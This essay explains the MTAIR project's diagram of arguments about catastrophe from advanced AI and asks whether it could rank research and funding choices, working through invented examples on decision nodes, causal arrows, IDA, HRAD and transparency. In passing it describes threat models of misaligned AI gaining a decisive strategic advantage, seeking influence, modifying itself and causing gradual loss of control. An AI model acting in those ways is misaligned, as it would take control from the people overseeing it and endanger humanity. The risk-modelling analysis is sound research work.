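# Policy levers in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project

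## What the MTAIR project was and how to read its diagram

In the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, a small, largely volunteer group of researchers set out to draw the main arguments about catastrophe from advanced AI as one connected diagram, and later to attach probabilities to it. People who study these risks disagree about when very capable systems will arrive, how fast they will improve afterwards and which kind of failure to fear. Funders, laboratories and governments have to choose what to support while those disagreements are still open. The group wanted to know which line of research or policy would lower the risk most, given that uncertainty. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the index page for the project's posts, the team said it wanted a model that might help with exploration, planning or decision support.

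Most of the diagram depends on one concept, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defined HLMI as machines that can, individually or together, perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or quickly learn to, by human standards. This is a demanding standard because those tasks include the work of managers, scientists and company founders, who have to deal with other people and a messy physical world. The team chose this term over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "human-level machine intelligence" because many readers associate those phrases with assumptions about what intelligence is. It treated HLMI as a precursor to, and a likely cause of, the "transformative AI" in the project's name.

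### From a map of disagreements to a model

MTAIR grew out of a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in August 2019. The diagram shows contested hypotheses as boxes, each with a question attached. The questions include whether the first AGI will behave like a single goal-directed agent, whether present machine learning methods scale up to general human ability, and whether small problems could pile up into a catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence. Arrows marked yes, no or defer lead from these boxes to arguments, research approaches and scenarios, so readers can see which beliefs favour which approach. The arrows represent flows of evidence and soft relations, not logical implication. Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises they thought uncontroversial among AI safety researchers and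 concentrated on disputes that interested them.

The map in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* was meant to help researchers find out where they disagreed. In the comments, one of its two creators wrote that they had not designed it to guide what people should work on, though it could serve that purpose. A reader pointed out that the map covered only the technical side of accidental harm. It left out deliberate misuse and the question of whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure. The creator agreed that this question was a crux (a point on which a change of mind would change the conclusion) and mentioned that other people were already working on larger models.

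The MTAIR team kept the idea of a hypothesis map but gave it a more ambitious purpose. It published an introductory post on 16 August 2021, followed by seven more on analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, paths to HLMI, the speed of progress around HLMI, learned optimization, safety research, failure modes and questioning experts. The team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (June 2022), presents the model and a first software implementation that accepts probability estimates. A year later, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presented a quantitative model of a single argument, Joe Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI threatens humanity.

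From the start, the team planned the project in two parts. The first was a qualitative map of which hypotheses are relevant to which others, where proposed technical and governance agendas relate to them, and how all of this affects the likelihood of different catastrophes. The second was to turn the map into a model that computes probabilities useful for decisions. In August 2021 the team described the second part as "still largely in the planning phase", and nearly everything in the posts belongs to the first.

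In the second part, the team planned to take whatever data existed, add probabilities and structural beliefs obtained from experts, and let users overwrite any of these with their own. The software would then run a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a value for each uncertain input and working out the consequences. The share of runs that ended in a given catastrophe would be the estimate of its probability. Users could base the simulation on a few chosen experts or on a weighted average of many. The team's example of a decision was whether to pursue a particular alignment strategy, meaning a way of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. With a finished model, a user could see how the benefit of investing in that strategy would change if hardware progress sped up, or if more of the danger came from nearer-term failures.

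### Nodes, modules and arrows

The team built the diagram in Analytica, commercial software in which a diagram of linked boxes is also a calculation. The two main kinds of box are variable nodes and modules. A variable node, usually an oval or a rounded rectangle with a thin outline, stands for an uncertain proposition or quantity, such as the year in which the present trend in chip density ends. A module, a rounded rectangle with a bold outline, is a sub-model with its own nodes and arrows inside. Most of the boxes at the top level are modules, so the overview leaves out most of the model's detail.

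An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

Small squares mark the logical relations AND, OR and NOT. For example, the part of the model that dates the arrival of HLMI contains several possible routes to it. Each route needs adequate software AND adequate hardware, so it is complete only when the later of the two is available. An OR joins the routes, so HLMI arrives on the earliest date at which any of them is complete. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to select estimates that are too early, and taking the latest tends to select estimates that are too late. The team noticed both biases but could not tell which was larger, and did not correct for either.

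The squares also don't show everything the software can compute. The same part of the model combines its route-by-route estimate with others, such as extrapolation from past AI progress, by weighting each method. No square represents a weighted average, so a reader cannot work out the arithmetic from the diagram alone.

Some features of the diagram are likely to mislead a newcomer. A node with an italicized name is an alias, a copy that links back to the original elsewhere so that the team doesn't have to draw an arrow across the page. A small arrowhead that seems to lead nowhere marks a connection with a node in another part of the model. A two-headed arrow between two modules means only that one contains an alias of a node from the other, not that they influence each other.

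Two nodes cannot influence each other, because the model is a directed acyclic graph, so following the arrows forward from a node never leads back to it. This keeps the calculation simple, but it leaves out feedback loops that the team thought worth considering. For example, AI systems short of HLMI might raise economic output, which would pay for more hardware, which would speed up AI development. Larger hardware purchases might also lower the price of hardware.

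In the team's early sketches, blue stood for hypotheses and disagreements, green for technical or governance agendas, and red for catastrophe scenarios. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study from the maker of the Analytica software, describes the map in nearly the same terms. The published top-level diagram instead uses blue for the inputs, orange for most of the hypotheses and medium-term outcomes in the middle, and yellow for the conditions that lead to failure, while green and red keep their meanings. The colours do not affect the results.

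### The top level, from inputs to outcomes

The blue modules on the left cover the developments that drive progress towards HLMI. Hardware Progression estimates how much computing power a project could buy in a given year by dividing its likely budget by the price of computation. Race to HLMI covers competition to get there first. If companies race, the modelled budget grows to a share of world output similar to what technology firms spend on research and development. AI Progression & Requirements uses the hardware estimate to model when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be, such as a descendant of today's deep learning or an emulation of a human brain. A neuroscience module informs some of these routes. Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence contains broader arguments, many of them comparisons with human evolution, on questions such as how hard it is to make an already intelligent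 system slightly more intelligent.

The orange modules in the middle cover what happens around and after the arrival of HLMI. One deals with mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system that itself pursues an objective, which may differ from the one its trainers used. Several others deal with "takeoff", the passage from roughly HLMI-level systems to far more capable ones. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the fourth post, by Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, gives these takeoff modules four outputs. The first two are whether AI will speed up its own improvement so much that progress becomes nearly vertical (an intelligence explosion), and whether capabilities will jump suddenly around HLMI even without such self-improvement. The other two are how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and whether many comparable systems will share the new capabilities or a few will hold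 most of them.

Martin and Eth then filled in the outputs for a generic sceptic and for three well-known participants in the debate: the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and the economist Robin Hanson.

| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
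| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, after complete doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Capabilities widely distributed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table is probably the quickest way to see the project's aim. It describes four people with very different expectations using the same set of boxes, so the diagram shows where they disagree. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, agree about the intelligence explosion but disagree about the sudden jump. The entries are the team's reading of publicly stated views, and four outputs cannot cover everything these people believe.

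The green modules along the top of the diagram represent safety agendas, which are programmes of technical research meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Each module covers whether a given agenda will succeed. Another green node at the top, labelled Investment, is described in Analytica as the decision on what kind of research to fund.

Everything in the diagram flows towards the bottom right. An important step along the way is Misaligned HLMI, the technical failure to make HLMI do what its makers intend. If HLMI arrives, the diagram allows two ways to avoid this failure. Developers may align the system ahead of time or correct course as they go, for example by building corrigible systems, which let people correct them or shut them down.

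The red modules at the end of the diagram are the model's main outputs. Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI covers cases in which one HLMI system, or a coalition that may include humans, gains a decisive strategic advantage (a position strong enough to overcome all opposition in the world) and an existential catastrophe follows. Loss of Control covers cases in which nobody gains such an advantage, but AI systems gradually acquire influence until humanity can no longer steer its future or the systems it depends on fail together. It also includes a case in which the AI systems follow instructions, but competition between the humans using them destroys most of what people value.

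The red modules, which a decision maker would watch, stand for points of no return, after which catastrophe is very likely. The team did not model the catastrophes themselves in detail because they could unfold in too many ways, as Cottier, Eth and Martin explained in the seventh post, *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*. In this model, a research programme or policy matters only if a change in its part of the diagram alters the probabilities in the red modules.

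### Following one chain

The team's example of a connection starts with whether HLMI will be agent-like, meaning that it acts in pursuit of goals. The answer affects how plausible it is that the system will try to modify itself or design a successor. Separate nodes cover the debate over whether it could succeed at either. Successful self-modification would make a very fast takeoff more likely, and a very fast takeoff raises the probability of catastrophe, partly because people would have less time to notice and fix a fault.

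Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent-like HLMI is 50 percentage points more likely to modify itself than one that is not, that self-modification makes a fast takeoff 50 points more likely, and that a fast takeoff makes catastrophe 50 points more likely. Although each link is strong, if this chain were the only connection, settling whether HLMI is agent-like would change the probability of catastrophe by only 12.5 points (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Someone who thinks self-modification is infeasible would put its probability close to zero, so whether HLMI is agent-like would hardly matter through this chain.

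People can dispute the links as well as the numbers, and the team said the model had to represent both kinds of disagreement. Both remained in 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from a workshop on the subject, described the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested. The structure matters here because the diagram has a second route that starts from agent-like HLMI. Such a system is also more likely to seek influence over people and resources as a means to its goals, and influence-seeking feeds into the red modules without passing through self-modification. A reader who has dismissed fast takeoff may therefore still have reason to care whether HLMI is agent-like.

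## What a decision node is, and whether the model had any

A reader can use a network of uncertain propositions to work out how probable a catastrophe is and which beliefs that probability depends on most. Choosing between research programmes also requires a set of options and a way of scoring the consequences of each, and an influence diagram adds both. A standard reference for the notation is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of a paper the two decision analysts wrote around 1980.

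### The parts of an influence diagram

An influence diagram starts as a belief network, also called a Bayesian network. This is a graph without loops in which every uncertain node has a table of probabilities. The table has a row for each combination of values of the node's parents, which are the nodes whose arrows lead into it. Multiplying the right entries together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

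P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Shachter points out in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that a modeller makes a stronger claim by leaving out an arrow than by drawing one. An arrow from A to B means only that A may bear on B. If A comes earlier in the graph and has no arrow to B, the modeller is asserting that A tells us nothing more about B once we know B's parents.

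An influence diagram has decision nodes and objective nodes in addition to uncertain nodes, also called chance nodes. A decision node represents something the decision maker fully controls. It has no probability table because the analysis has to find its value. An objective node, which Shachter calls a value node, scores the results.

The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. Shachter's example is a person choosing a holiday activity who will see a weather forecast before paying the deposit. The arrow from the weather to the forecast ends at a chance node, and means that the probability of each forecast depends on the weather. The arrow from the forecast to the activity ends at a decision node, and means only that the person will have seen the forecast when choosing, not that the forecast makes any activity more probable. The arrows from the weather and the activity to the person's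 satisfaction end at the objective node, and mean that the satisfaction score depends on both.

The rule for choosing is to work out an expected value for every option. For an option d with possible outcomes x,

EV(d) = Σₓ P(x when she chooses d) × V(x, d)

where V is the score, and she picks the option with the highest total. If she sees something first, she repeats the calculation for each thing she might see, with probabilities updated accordingly. Without the arrow from the forecast she would have to pick one activity for all forecasts, and the loss in expected value is what the forecast is worth to her. Lumina, in *Influence Diagrams*, gives much the same rule, with the addition that people who care about risk can maximise expected utility, a score adjusted for their attitude to it. Lumina is the company that makes Analytica.

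Whether a quantity is a decision also depends on whose diagram it is. Shachter draws the same medical screening problem twice. The treatment that follows the test is a decision in the patient's diagram but a chance node in the diagram of the health care provider who offers the test, because someone else chooses it. Similarly, a laboratory's spending on safety research is a decision for the laboratory but an uncertain quantity for a government.

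### The node types in MTAIR

Analytica has a node class for each of these roles, and each class has its own shape. The table compares the main classes in Analytica's *Classes of variables and other objects* with the types the MTAIR team named when explaining how to read the diagram.

| Class in Analytica | Shape | What it stands for | Named in the team's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Rectangle | A quantity the decision maker controls directly | No |
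| Chance | Oval | An uncertain quantity with its own probability distribution | Yes, as a variable node |
| Objective | Hexagon | The value or desirability of outcomes | No |
| General variable | Rounded, thin outline | Any other quantity, including one computed from uncertain inputs | Yes, as a variable node |
| Module | Rounded, thick outline | A collection of nodes with its own diagram | Yes |

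The software has other classes, such as those for constants, functions and table dimensions, but these mostly help with arithmetic or display. It also encourages modellers to start with general variables and pick a more specific class once they know what they want. A map of hypotheses made largely of ovals and rounded boxes is therefore normal early in building an Analytica model, though a finished decision model would look different.

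In its introductory post, the team called variable nodes and modules the two primary types, so the model could have had others. The eighth post, *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks*, describes the nodes as hypotheses and cruxes, and the final output as the likelihood of various failure scenarios. The abstract of the 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, lists the model's parts, from analogies to takeover scenarios. These parts are also subjects of debate, and none is an option or a score.

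The green modules for safety agendas output uncertain propositions rather than choices. One of them covers iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal for building a capable system by repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who works with copies of the previous model. Its output is a node called *IDA research successful*. The team took success to mean obtaining a clear, vetted procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual HLMI by this method. Nobody can choose that outcome, since even a funder who gave every available dollar to IDA would have only some probability of getting such a procedure.

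That leaves Investment, the green node that Lumina's case study presents as the decision on what research to fund. The team also included an "investment effect" on how long IDA research would take, so a funder's choice could have entered the model there. But the team's posts on safety research and failure modes give no options for the node, such as a larger budget or a different split between agendas, and its walkthrough of the top level doesn't mention Investment. According to Analytica, quantifying the effects of interventions belonged to the project's second phase. Investment is probably best read as a placeholder. Even if the team gave it the decision class in the software, it couldn't be used to rank funding choices without options to compare.

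The team also did not describe an objective node. The red modules hold probabilities of reaching a point of no return. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* says that people would need to look at these outputs to see how the upstream parts affect the risks, "and in turn to guide decision-making". Users would have had to rank the options themselves.

This gap is small for a user who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. They can score a catastrophe as 0 and everything else as 1, so that the expected value is one minus the probability of catastrophe. The probabilities of the two main red outputs can be added together, because one outcome requires a decisive strategic advantage and the other rules it out.

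The gap is larger for a user who also cares about cost, or who thinks some catastrophes are worse than others. The team counted both human extinction and a future in which people survive but are stuck in a much worse state than they could have reached as possible forms of Loss of Control. A funder might score those two very differently, but the module's probability does not distinguish between them.

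### Observing a value and setting it

Adding a decision and an objective would not have been enough to compare policies, because MTAIR's arrows express relevance and need not express causation. This was not a mistake by the team, since Lumina explains the arrows of influence diagrams in the same way. Relevance is enough for estimating probabilities, but an arrow leading out of a decision must express causation, because people make choices to bring something about.

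Shachter illustrates the problem with a vehicle that needs a full fuel tank to complete its mission and has a gauge that shows whether the tank is full. One network has arrows from the tank to the gauge and from the tank to the mission. Another reverses the first arrow, so that it runs from the gauge to the tank. The two networks are equivalent as statements about probability, since a reading of "full" raises the probability of a full tank and a successful mission in both. But if somebody forces the gauge to read "full", nothing happens to the tank in the first network, while in the second the tank fills up and the mission succeeds.

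Shachter derives from this a test for whether a network is causal. The modeler removes every arrow leading into an uncertain node and turns that node into a decision node. The network is causal if the resulting influence diagram is still correct for whichever nodes the decision maker might control. The version in which moving the needle fills the tank fails this test.

The usual notation for taking control of a variable is "do". *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis that builds on MTAIR, gives the example P(grass wet | do(sprinkler = on)), the probability that the grass is wet after someone turns the sprinkler on. Finding the sprinkler already on may be evidence about whether it has rained, but turning it on is not.

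The same distinction can reverse a conclusion about safety funding. In an invented example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Funders can see some of the warning signs, so they tend to spend more when alignment is hard.

| Alignment is | Probability that funding is high | Catastrophe with high funding | Catastrophe with low funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

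In both rows, high funding lowers the probability of catastrophe. Now suppose an outsider learns that funding is high, and knows nothing else. Write C for catastrophe, F for the level of funding and H for whether alignment is hard. The outsider's estimate is

P(C | F = f) = Σₕ P(C | F = f, H = h) × P(H = h | F = f)

The last term reflects how news about funding changes the outsider's view of the problem. High funding is four times as likely when alignment is hard as when it is not, so the outsider's probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if funding is high and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if it is low.

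P(C | F = high) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244

P(C | F = low) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.112

Well-funded worlds end in catastrophe more than twice as often because greater danger attracts more funding. A funder who read these figures as the effects of spending would wrongly conclude that cutting the budget reduces the risk.

When the funder sets the level of funding, the choice is no evidence about how hard alignment is, so the probability of each row stays where it was:

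P(C | do(F = f)) = Σₕ P(C | F = f, H = h) × P(H = h)

P(C | do(F = high)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16

P(C | do(F = low)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.22

High funding now lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points. The two formulas differ only in their last term, which is P(H = h | F = f) in one and P(H = h) in the other.

The pair of numbers a user of a model like MTAIR would get depends on which way the modeller drew one arrow. The team's planned simulation would have run forwards along the arrows. If the arrow runs from hardness to funding, a user who overwrites funding with "high" leaves hardness unchanged and gets 0.16. But high funding is also information about hardness, so MTAIR's convention equally allows the modeller to draw the arrow from funding to hardness, with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 attached. Overwriting funding then also changes hardness, as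 if funding caused it rather than just being evidence of it, and the simulation returns 0.244. Both versions fit the same beliefs, and a user could not spot the problem by looking at the diagram.

### What the team would have had to relabel

Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that many of its arrows are causal. The team said so, though it drew causal relationships only where they mattered for estimating probabilities. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* contains several clear examples. Faster progress after HLMI leaves people less time to catch and correct misbehaviour, and faster economic growth tends to widen the leading project's advantage over its rivals. If every arrow leading from a decision node to the red modules were causal, overwriting the decision would give the effect of setting it, and the funding error would not arise.

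Some later steps may also be logical. The team defined the outcome Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI as the leading project both achieving a decisive strategic advantage and being misaligned. An arrow into such a node represents part of a definition, and the node updates correctly when either condition changes.

Arrows that represent evidence can stay as they are elsewhere in the model. For instance, the team used organisms, companies and states as analogies when estimating whether HLMI would seek influence. Making companies less power-hungry would not change whether an HLMI seeks influence, so an arrow from that analogy would mislead anyone who treated it as a lever. But a grant for safety research doesn't change the analogy, so the arrow doesn't distort a comparison of grants.

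The existing map could have accommodated decision nodes, but someone would first have had to name a decision maker, because everyone else's choices stay uncertain. For example, in one of the model's routes to a decisive strategic advantage, the people on the leading project direct an obedient HLMI to pursue that advantage. Their choice would be a decision node if they were the named decision maker, but a chance node if an outside funder were.

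The Investment node would then need the decision class and a list of options. This is a small change in the software. According to Analytica's *Class details*, a user can change a chance variable into a decision, though not into a module. Any arrow into Investment would have to be removed unless it represented something the funder will know before choosing. The green modules would stay the same, because research success depends on many other things as well as the funder's choice.

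Checking the arrows would take the most time. Somebody would have to follow every path from Investment to the red modules and mark each arrow as causal, logical or merely evidential. The modeller would then have to redraw each evidential arrow and ask for new probabilities to match.

An objective node, with inputs from the red modules and the cost of each option, would complete the diagram. Using the invented figures from before, if a funder scores a catastrophe as −100 and the cost of high funding as −4, high funding has an expected value of −16 − 4 = −20, against −22 for low funding, so the funder should choose high funding. An arrow from hardness to the decision would mean that the funder learns whether alignment is hard before choosing. High funding is still better if it is hard (−34 against −40), but low funding is better if it is easy (−4 against −6). The expected value rises to −19,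 so research that settled the question would be worth up to 1 point to this funder. A map of hypotheses alone isn't enough to calculate that figure, because it depends on what the funder would do with the answer.

Even careful relabelling would leave one source of error. Suppose the modellers ask an expert how likely catastrophe is if IDA research succeeds. The expert will give a lower estimate partly because success reduces the risk and partly because it suggests that alignment was easy all along, but more funding can bring about only the first effect. This error makes the intervention look more useful than it is, whereas the one in the funding example made a useful intervention look harmful. The remedy is to give the difficulty of alignment its own node, with arrows to both research success and catastrophe, and to ask about each level of difficulty separately.

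Shachter recommends a stricter form of the same practice. In his example, an oil prospector chooses whether to drill but doesn't control what drilling at that site would cost. He gives that uncontrolled cost its own node, so that once its value is fixed, her choice exactly determines what she spends on drilling. MTAIR already did this in part for research time, which it modelled as an effect of investment combined with a separate random element.

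## Research agendas as levers

The team's sixth post covers three safety research agendas: IDA, highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) and transparency. According to the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, this part of the model was meant to show whether and how research could make systems safer. The team warned that this part was much less finished than the rest. They often could not tell which causes of risk an agenda addressed, partly because the agenda's supporters had not made that clear.

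IDA became the main example because its supporters had published more than most about what the work involved, how it would reduce risk and what it assumed about AI progress.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

People can train a model by judging its answers, but only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is meant to extend that limit by giving people help. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The combined answer should be better than the person or the model could produce alone, but producing it is slow and requires many copies. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the same answers directly. The cycle then repeats with copies of the new model.

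If the first model imitates one person perfectly and that person always consults ten copies of the latest model, the second model imitates a team of 11 people, the third a team of 111 and the fourth a team of 1,111, although each is a single model. Supporters hope that if the person means well and every round of training preserves this, the final system will be far more capable than the person and still pursue the person's goals. Real imitation is imperfect, so errors could build up from round to round.

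In the MTAIR module, IDA succeeds only if three conditions all hold. The first is that the research finishes before HLMI arrives.

IDA must also be competitive, because developers might otherwise choose a cheaper or more capable system that lacks its safety. The team split this condition into three requirements. Training must not be prohibitively expensive, the finished system must be competitive to run, and a team of aligned agents must be able to outdo a single agent and keep improving to any level of capability. The third requirement is open to doubt, since 1,111 people who each see a fragment of a problem may not solve one that takes a single deep insight. If the requirements were independent and each had a 0.8 probability of being met, the probability that IDA would be competitive would be about 0.5.

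Finally, IDA must be outer aligned at optimum, meaning that every possible model with the best score on the training objective at least tries to do what its overseer wants. This would remove much of the threat from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it. The measure and the goal may diverge at extreme values, or the optimiser may change the measure without changing the goal, like somebody forcing a fuel gauge to read "full".

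Alignment requires both a good training objective (outer alignment) and a trained model that pursues it (inner alignment). In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness (roughly, whether developers can afford to train the system) and performance competitiveness (whether the result is as capable as its rivals). The IDA module has nodes for about three of these criteria, but none for inner alignment.

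The MTAIR team thought that IDA addressed outer alignment but not necessarily inner alignment, and it did not know how a partial solution was supposed to fit into a full one. Its definition of success still included aligning an actual HLMI, but the three conditions are enough only for a workable solution to outer alignment. A user who estimated all three carefully would therefore get too high a probability for *IDA research successful*.

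### Where money enters the race

The first condition compares two dates. One is the year X in which IDA research becomes sufficient, and the other is the year in which HLMI arrives, which comes from a different part of the model. Two inputs determine X: a node called Investment effect, and randomness. A further node, Extra time, then adjusts the result. One way to write the comparison is

X(investment, chance) − extra time < year of HLMI

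Investment effect is the closest thing to a funding lever in the safety modules. If a user raises investment, X should come earlier and IDA should win the race more often. But the team gave no figures for how many years a given sum would save, and they modeled the effect of a funding choice but not the choice itself. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an earlier model, built for risk and decision analysis, that does include a decision node, called Encourage Safety.

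Extra time covers the possibility that people recognise a "fire alarm", a sign that HLMI is close, and that new insight or additional resources then speed up safety research in the years that remain. Nobody can choose today whether an alarm will come, but a government or foundation could agree in advance to release money if one does.

The two nodes probably interact. If a lot of funding would arrive after an alarm anyway, a grant made now matters less. But if trained researchers would be scarce at that point, a grant that trains people now matters more, because researchers can't be trained quickly. Estimating each effect separately and adding them would miss both possibilities.

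A grant could also change the HLMI date, although in the module as the team described it, investment changes only the research date. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, write that the researcher Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory partly out of concern that such research might speed up AI capabilities. The same concern could apply to IDA, which is a way of building very capable systems.

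### A worked example

To show what information it needed, the team wrote a short description of an imaginary agenda, with made-up opinions. This agenda has a 5% chance of being ready within 5 years and a 10% chance within 20 years. With more resources, the chances rise to 20% and 30%.

These figures don't yet give the probability of winning the race, which also depends on when HLMI arrives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it arrives either in year 5 or in year 20. If the two dates are equally likely, the probability that the research is ready in time is

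without extra resources: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.5%

with extra resources: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%

If year 5 instead has a 90% chance, the results are

without extra resources: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%

with extra resources: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%

The extra resources add 17.5 percentage points in the first case and 15.5 in the second, so two funders with very different expectations about HLMI would value them almost equally. This is because the resources help nearly as much by year 5 (15 points) as by year 20 (20 points). In general,

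gain = Σₜ P(HLMI arrives in year t) × [F₁(t) − F₀(t)]

where F₁(t) and F₀(t) are the probabilities that the research is ready by year t with and without the extra resources.

Other agendas could be much more sensitive to the date. For example, a slower agenda, also invented, might have a 5% chance of being ready by year 5 regardless of spending, while extra resources would raise its chance of being ready by year 20 from 10% to 45%.

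| Gain from extra resources | Year 5 and year 20 equally likely | 90% chance of year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's imaginary agenda | 17.5 points | 15.5 points |
| The slower agenda | 17.5 points | 3.5 points |

If the extra resources cost the same for both agendas, these figures give a funder who thinks the dates equally likely no reason to prefer either. A funder who expects HLMI early should choose the first. A finished MTAIR model could have made this sort of comparison across a full range of dates, and a fairly small part of the model would have been enough.

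Being ready in time is only one of the three conditions in the IDA module. If the imaginary agenda also has to meet the other two, each with an invented probability of 0.5, the gains shrink to a quarter of their size, about 4.4 and 3.9 points, assuming all three conditions are independent. Spending might also raise those two probabilities, for example by making the method cheaper to train, but in the module investment affects only the research date.

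### Highly reliable agent designs

HRAD is a research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* names three challenges in making a smarter-than-human system safe: ensuring that it reliably pursues its goals, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making it cooperate while its developers correct the mistakes that early designs will inevitably contain.

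HRAD researchers approach these challenges by studying cases where the standard mathematical models of an agent fail. Those models typically assume that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and interacts with the world only through well-defined inputs and outputs. But a real machine has limited time to think and is part of the physical world it reasons about.

The MTAIR module for HRAD is simple. It models a race against HLMI, as the IDA module does, and has two nodes for whether HRAD is possible and how difficult it is. Its output feeds the module "HLMI aligned ahead of time", which also has a place for research on a synthesised utility function. This would be a formal statement of a person's preferences for an AI system to act on.

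The team called this version a substitute, pending further work. It had tried to map the dispute over HRAD's value and found that people did not agree on what the dispute was about. Much of the argument is called "realism about rationality", a phrase the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced in 2018. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, the original claim was that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. Momentum obeys exact laws that engineers can build on. Fitness is also a useful concept, but what makes an organism fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings.

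Rice and Manheim, who both worked on MTAIR, sorted the case for HRAD into four arguments. The most modest, which they call incidental utility, is that the work has some value for safety, with no claim that it beats the alternatives. The other three all hold that alignment is hopeless without HRAD, but they differ on what it has to deliver:

- Deconfusion: researchers need to become less confused about agency and reasoning, and even an imprecise theory might be enough. Proponents compare building advanced AI without this understanding to attempting a Moon landing without calculus.
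- Precise specification: researchers need a theory exact enough to build an advanced system from the ground up and trust it.
- Prediction: researchers need a theory exact enough to tell them roughly how any advanced system will act, however its makers built it.

Precise specification requires much less than prediction. It requires that people can understand and predict what at least one advanced system will do, whereas prediction requires that they can do this for all advanced systems. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to be attacking it. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, said he was working towards it.

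Critics reject different steps. Rohin Shah, co-author of the map that MTAIR grew from, expects that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support several further layers of theory or engineering. That would be a serious weakness, because HRAD results would have to carry over to machine learning and then to HLMI. Paul Christiano suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details. Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even an exact theory would be useful in practice. He cited AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, neither of which seems to have been applicable to real AI systems.

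The participants also did not agree on what "precise" means. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it scales to at least two further levels of abstraction. A reader of an earlier version replied that every added level loses accuracy, and that a good theory lets people work out how much.

Rice and Manheim combined the arguments into one logical expression. In their summary, HRAD is promising if

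AI safety matters AND safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed AND (an imprecise theory helps OR (a precise theory is possible AND it helps) OR a theory that predicts any agent is possible)

Although this expression looks ready for MTAIR's AND and OR squares, it is about whether HRAD deserves priority over other work, whereas the HRAD module needs the probability that the research succeeds. Its second condition is a judgment about the rival agendas that the rest of the diagram was supposed to help users make. The expression also leaves out the argument from incidental utility, because that argument has a weaker conclusion. But someone with a small grant to make may care most about incidental utility, since the grant could be worth making even if HRAD should never be the field's main effort.

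### Why transparency did not fit

The team uses "transparency research" to mean work that tries to make the inner workings of machine learning models understandable, with long-term safety as a core motivation. Researchers can inspect a trained model, use what they find to guide its training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand from the start. These methods can reinforce each other. A supervisor who can inspect a model's reasoning gives better-informed feedback, which shapes the next round of training.

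The model gave each agenda its own largely separate path to impact. This didn't suit transparency, which may not align a system by itself but is a key part of several of the proposals Hubinger compared. Transparency would get little or no credit as a separate path, and still too little as part of a single agenda.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two agendas each have a 40% chance of success if good transparency tools exist and no chance otherwise, and the tools have a 50% chance of existing. Each agenda therefore succeeds with a probability of 20%. Now suppose a grant raises the chance of good tools to 70%. If a modeller draws separate paths and lets the grant help only one agenda, that agenda's probability rises to 28%. The probability that at least one succeeds then goes from

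1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

to

1 − 0.72 × 0.8 = 42.4%

With the tools as a shared input to both agendas, and their successes otherwise independent, it goes from

0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32%

to

0.7 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 44.8%

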